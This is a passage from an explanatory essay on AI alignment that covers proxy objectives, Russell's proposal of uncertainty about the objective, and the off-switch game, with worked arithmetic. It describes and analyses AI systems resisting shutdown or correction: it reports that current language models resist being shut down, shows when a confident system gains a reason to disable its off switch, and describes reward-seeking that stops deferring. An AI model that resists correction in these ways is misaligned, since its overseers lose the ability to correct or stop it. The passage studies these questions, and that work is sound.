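Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this combination always approaches the best possible state, under some assumptions about the shape of the utility function and the resource constraint. Each proxy in the table contains at most two attributes, but together they lead to the same result as the complete objective.

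However, the method requires people to measure every attribute at some point and to know how much each one contributes to true utility. Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't do this, and that if they could, it's not clear why they would need a proxy.

Speed is another problem. A website's managers can check the results every week, but a superintelligence that can redesign an economy in a week might do irreversible damage between checks. People could require it to work slowly, although competition would again reward those who didn't require this.

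Some of this correction is already possible with language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, recommends collecting new human judgments during training instead of using a fixed set. As a model changes, its answers become less like the ones people originally judged, so the old judgments become a poorer guide. Marklund and colleagues also expect that continual learning will let designers specify less in advance, because people can react to what a system does and the system can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

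All these methods require premise 5 to be false. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say explicitly that the system must not hinder people's ability to change its proxy. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist being shut down, though he says it's unclear how much of this is role-play.

### Uncertainty about the objective

Russell's proposal would give a system a reason to accept correction. The system would try to satisfy human preferences, but it would not know at first what they were, and would treat what people say and do as evidence. Someone reaching for the off switch would suggest that the system was about to do something people didn't want. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues published a model of this idea called the *off-switch game*.

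Suppose a system has a plan that it thinks has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. It has three options:

- **Carry out the plan at once:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- **Switch itself off:** 0
- **Let a person decide:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The last option is best because a person who knows what they want will stop the plan only if it's bad. The system therefore has a reason to keep the off switch working. A paperclip maximizer has no such reason, because it is certain that its goal is to make paperclips.

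If the proposal worked, it would remove premise 5's reason for resisting correction. It would also make premise 3 false, because the objective would refer to everything people value, including things nobody had thought to list.

But real people make mistakes. Let c be the system's confidence that the plan is good, and p the probability that the person judges it correctly, whether it is good or bad. The expected values become:

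- **Carry out the plan at once:** 10 × (2c − 1)
- **Let a person decide:** 10 × (c + p − 1)

Letting the person decide is better only if p is greater than c, so the system defers only while it trusts the person's judgment more than its own. If it is 95 percent confident and thinks the person is right 90 percent of the time, acting at once is worth 9 and deferring is worth 8.5, so it has a reason to disable the switch. Yudkowsky describes a related problem, which he calls fully updated deference. Once a system has learned everything it expects to learn from people, its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to let them correct it.

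This would be harmless if the system had learned the right preferences. A robot that correctly ignores a toddler pressing its off switch is doing what its owners want. The danger is that the system might be confident but wrong, and would then resist the people who could correct it.

A system could become confident and wrong because behavior alone doesn't reveal what people want. Cross and colleagues cite a 2018 proof of this by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, which applies to people who don't always act rationally. For example, a man who smokes every day may enjoy smoking and be acting sensibly, or he may want to quit and lack the willpower. Watching him smoke for longer won't settle which is true. He may say he wants to quit, but the system then has to decide how far to believe him. It needs some assumption about how people's actions and words relate to their preferences, and an error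 in that assumption can do as much damage as an error in an objective written by hand.

Neth makes a similar point more generally. Under the usual assumptions of decision theory, learning someone's preferences is equivalent to learning their utility function, so it seems no easier than constructing a good proxy. A defender of Russell could answer that a system that keeps learning doesn't have to get everything right at the start. This is an advantage, but it lasts only as long as the system remains uncertain enough to respond to human feedback.

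There may also be no single set of preferences to learn. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* discusses proofs by ethicists that seem to rule out any formal objective that respects all our strong moral intuitions about whole populations. He takes this as a reason for a system to stay permanently uncertain about its objective, even with complete information about everyone. Permanent uncertainty would partly avoid the problem of growing confidence, but people would still have to decide what the system should do when its possible objectives conflict.

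Asking people also takes time. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the system can't reach a responsible person, it can try to shut the factory down safely. But if the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has to act immediately, and people can only review its decision afterwards.

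*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) makes a more limited use of uncertainty in language models. A reward model may be accurate only for typical answers, so the method lowers an answer's score when there is more uncertainty about it. The paper tests this on mathematics and reasoning problems. The method makes the system more cautious about unusual answers, but it doesn't give it a reason to ask a person or to accept being switched off.

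To test Russell's proposal fully, developers would have to train a system whose actual objective was to satisfy unknown human preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone can reliably give a superintelligence a chosen objective. This one would also be hard to verify, because a system whose only objective was high ratings might ask permission and accept correction too, since people reward both. It would stop once it could get high ratings without doing either.
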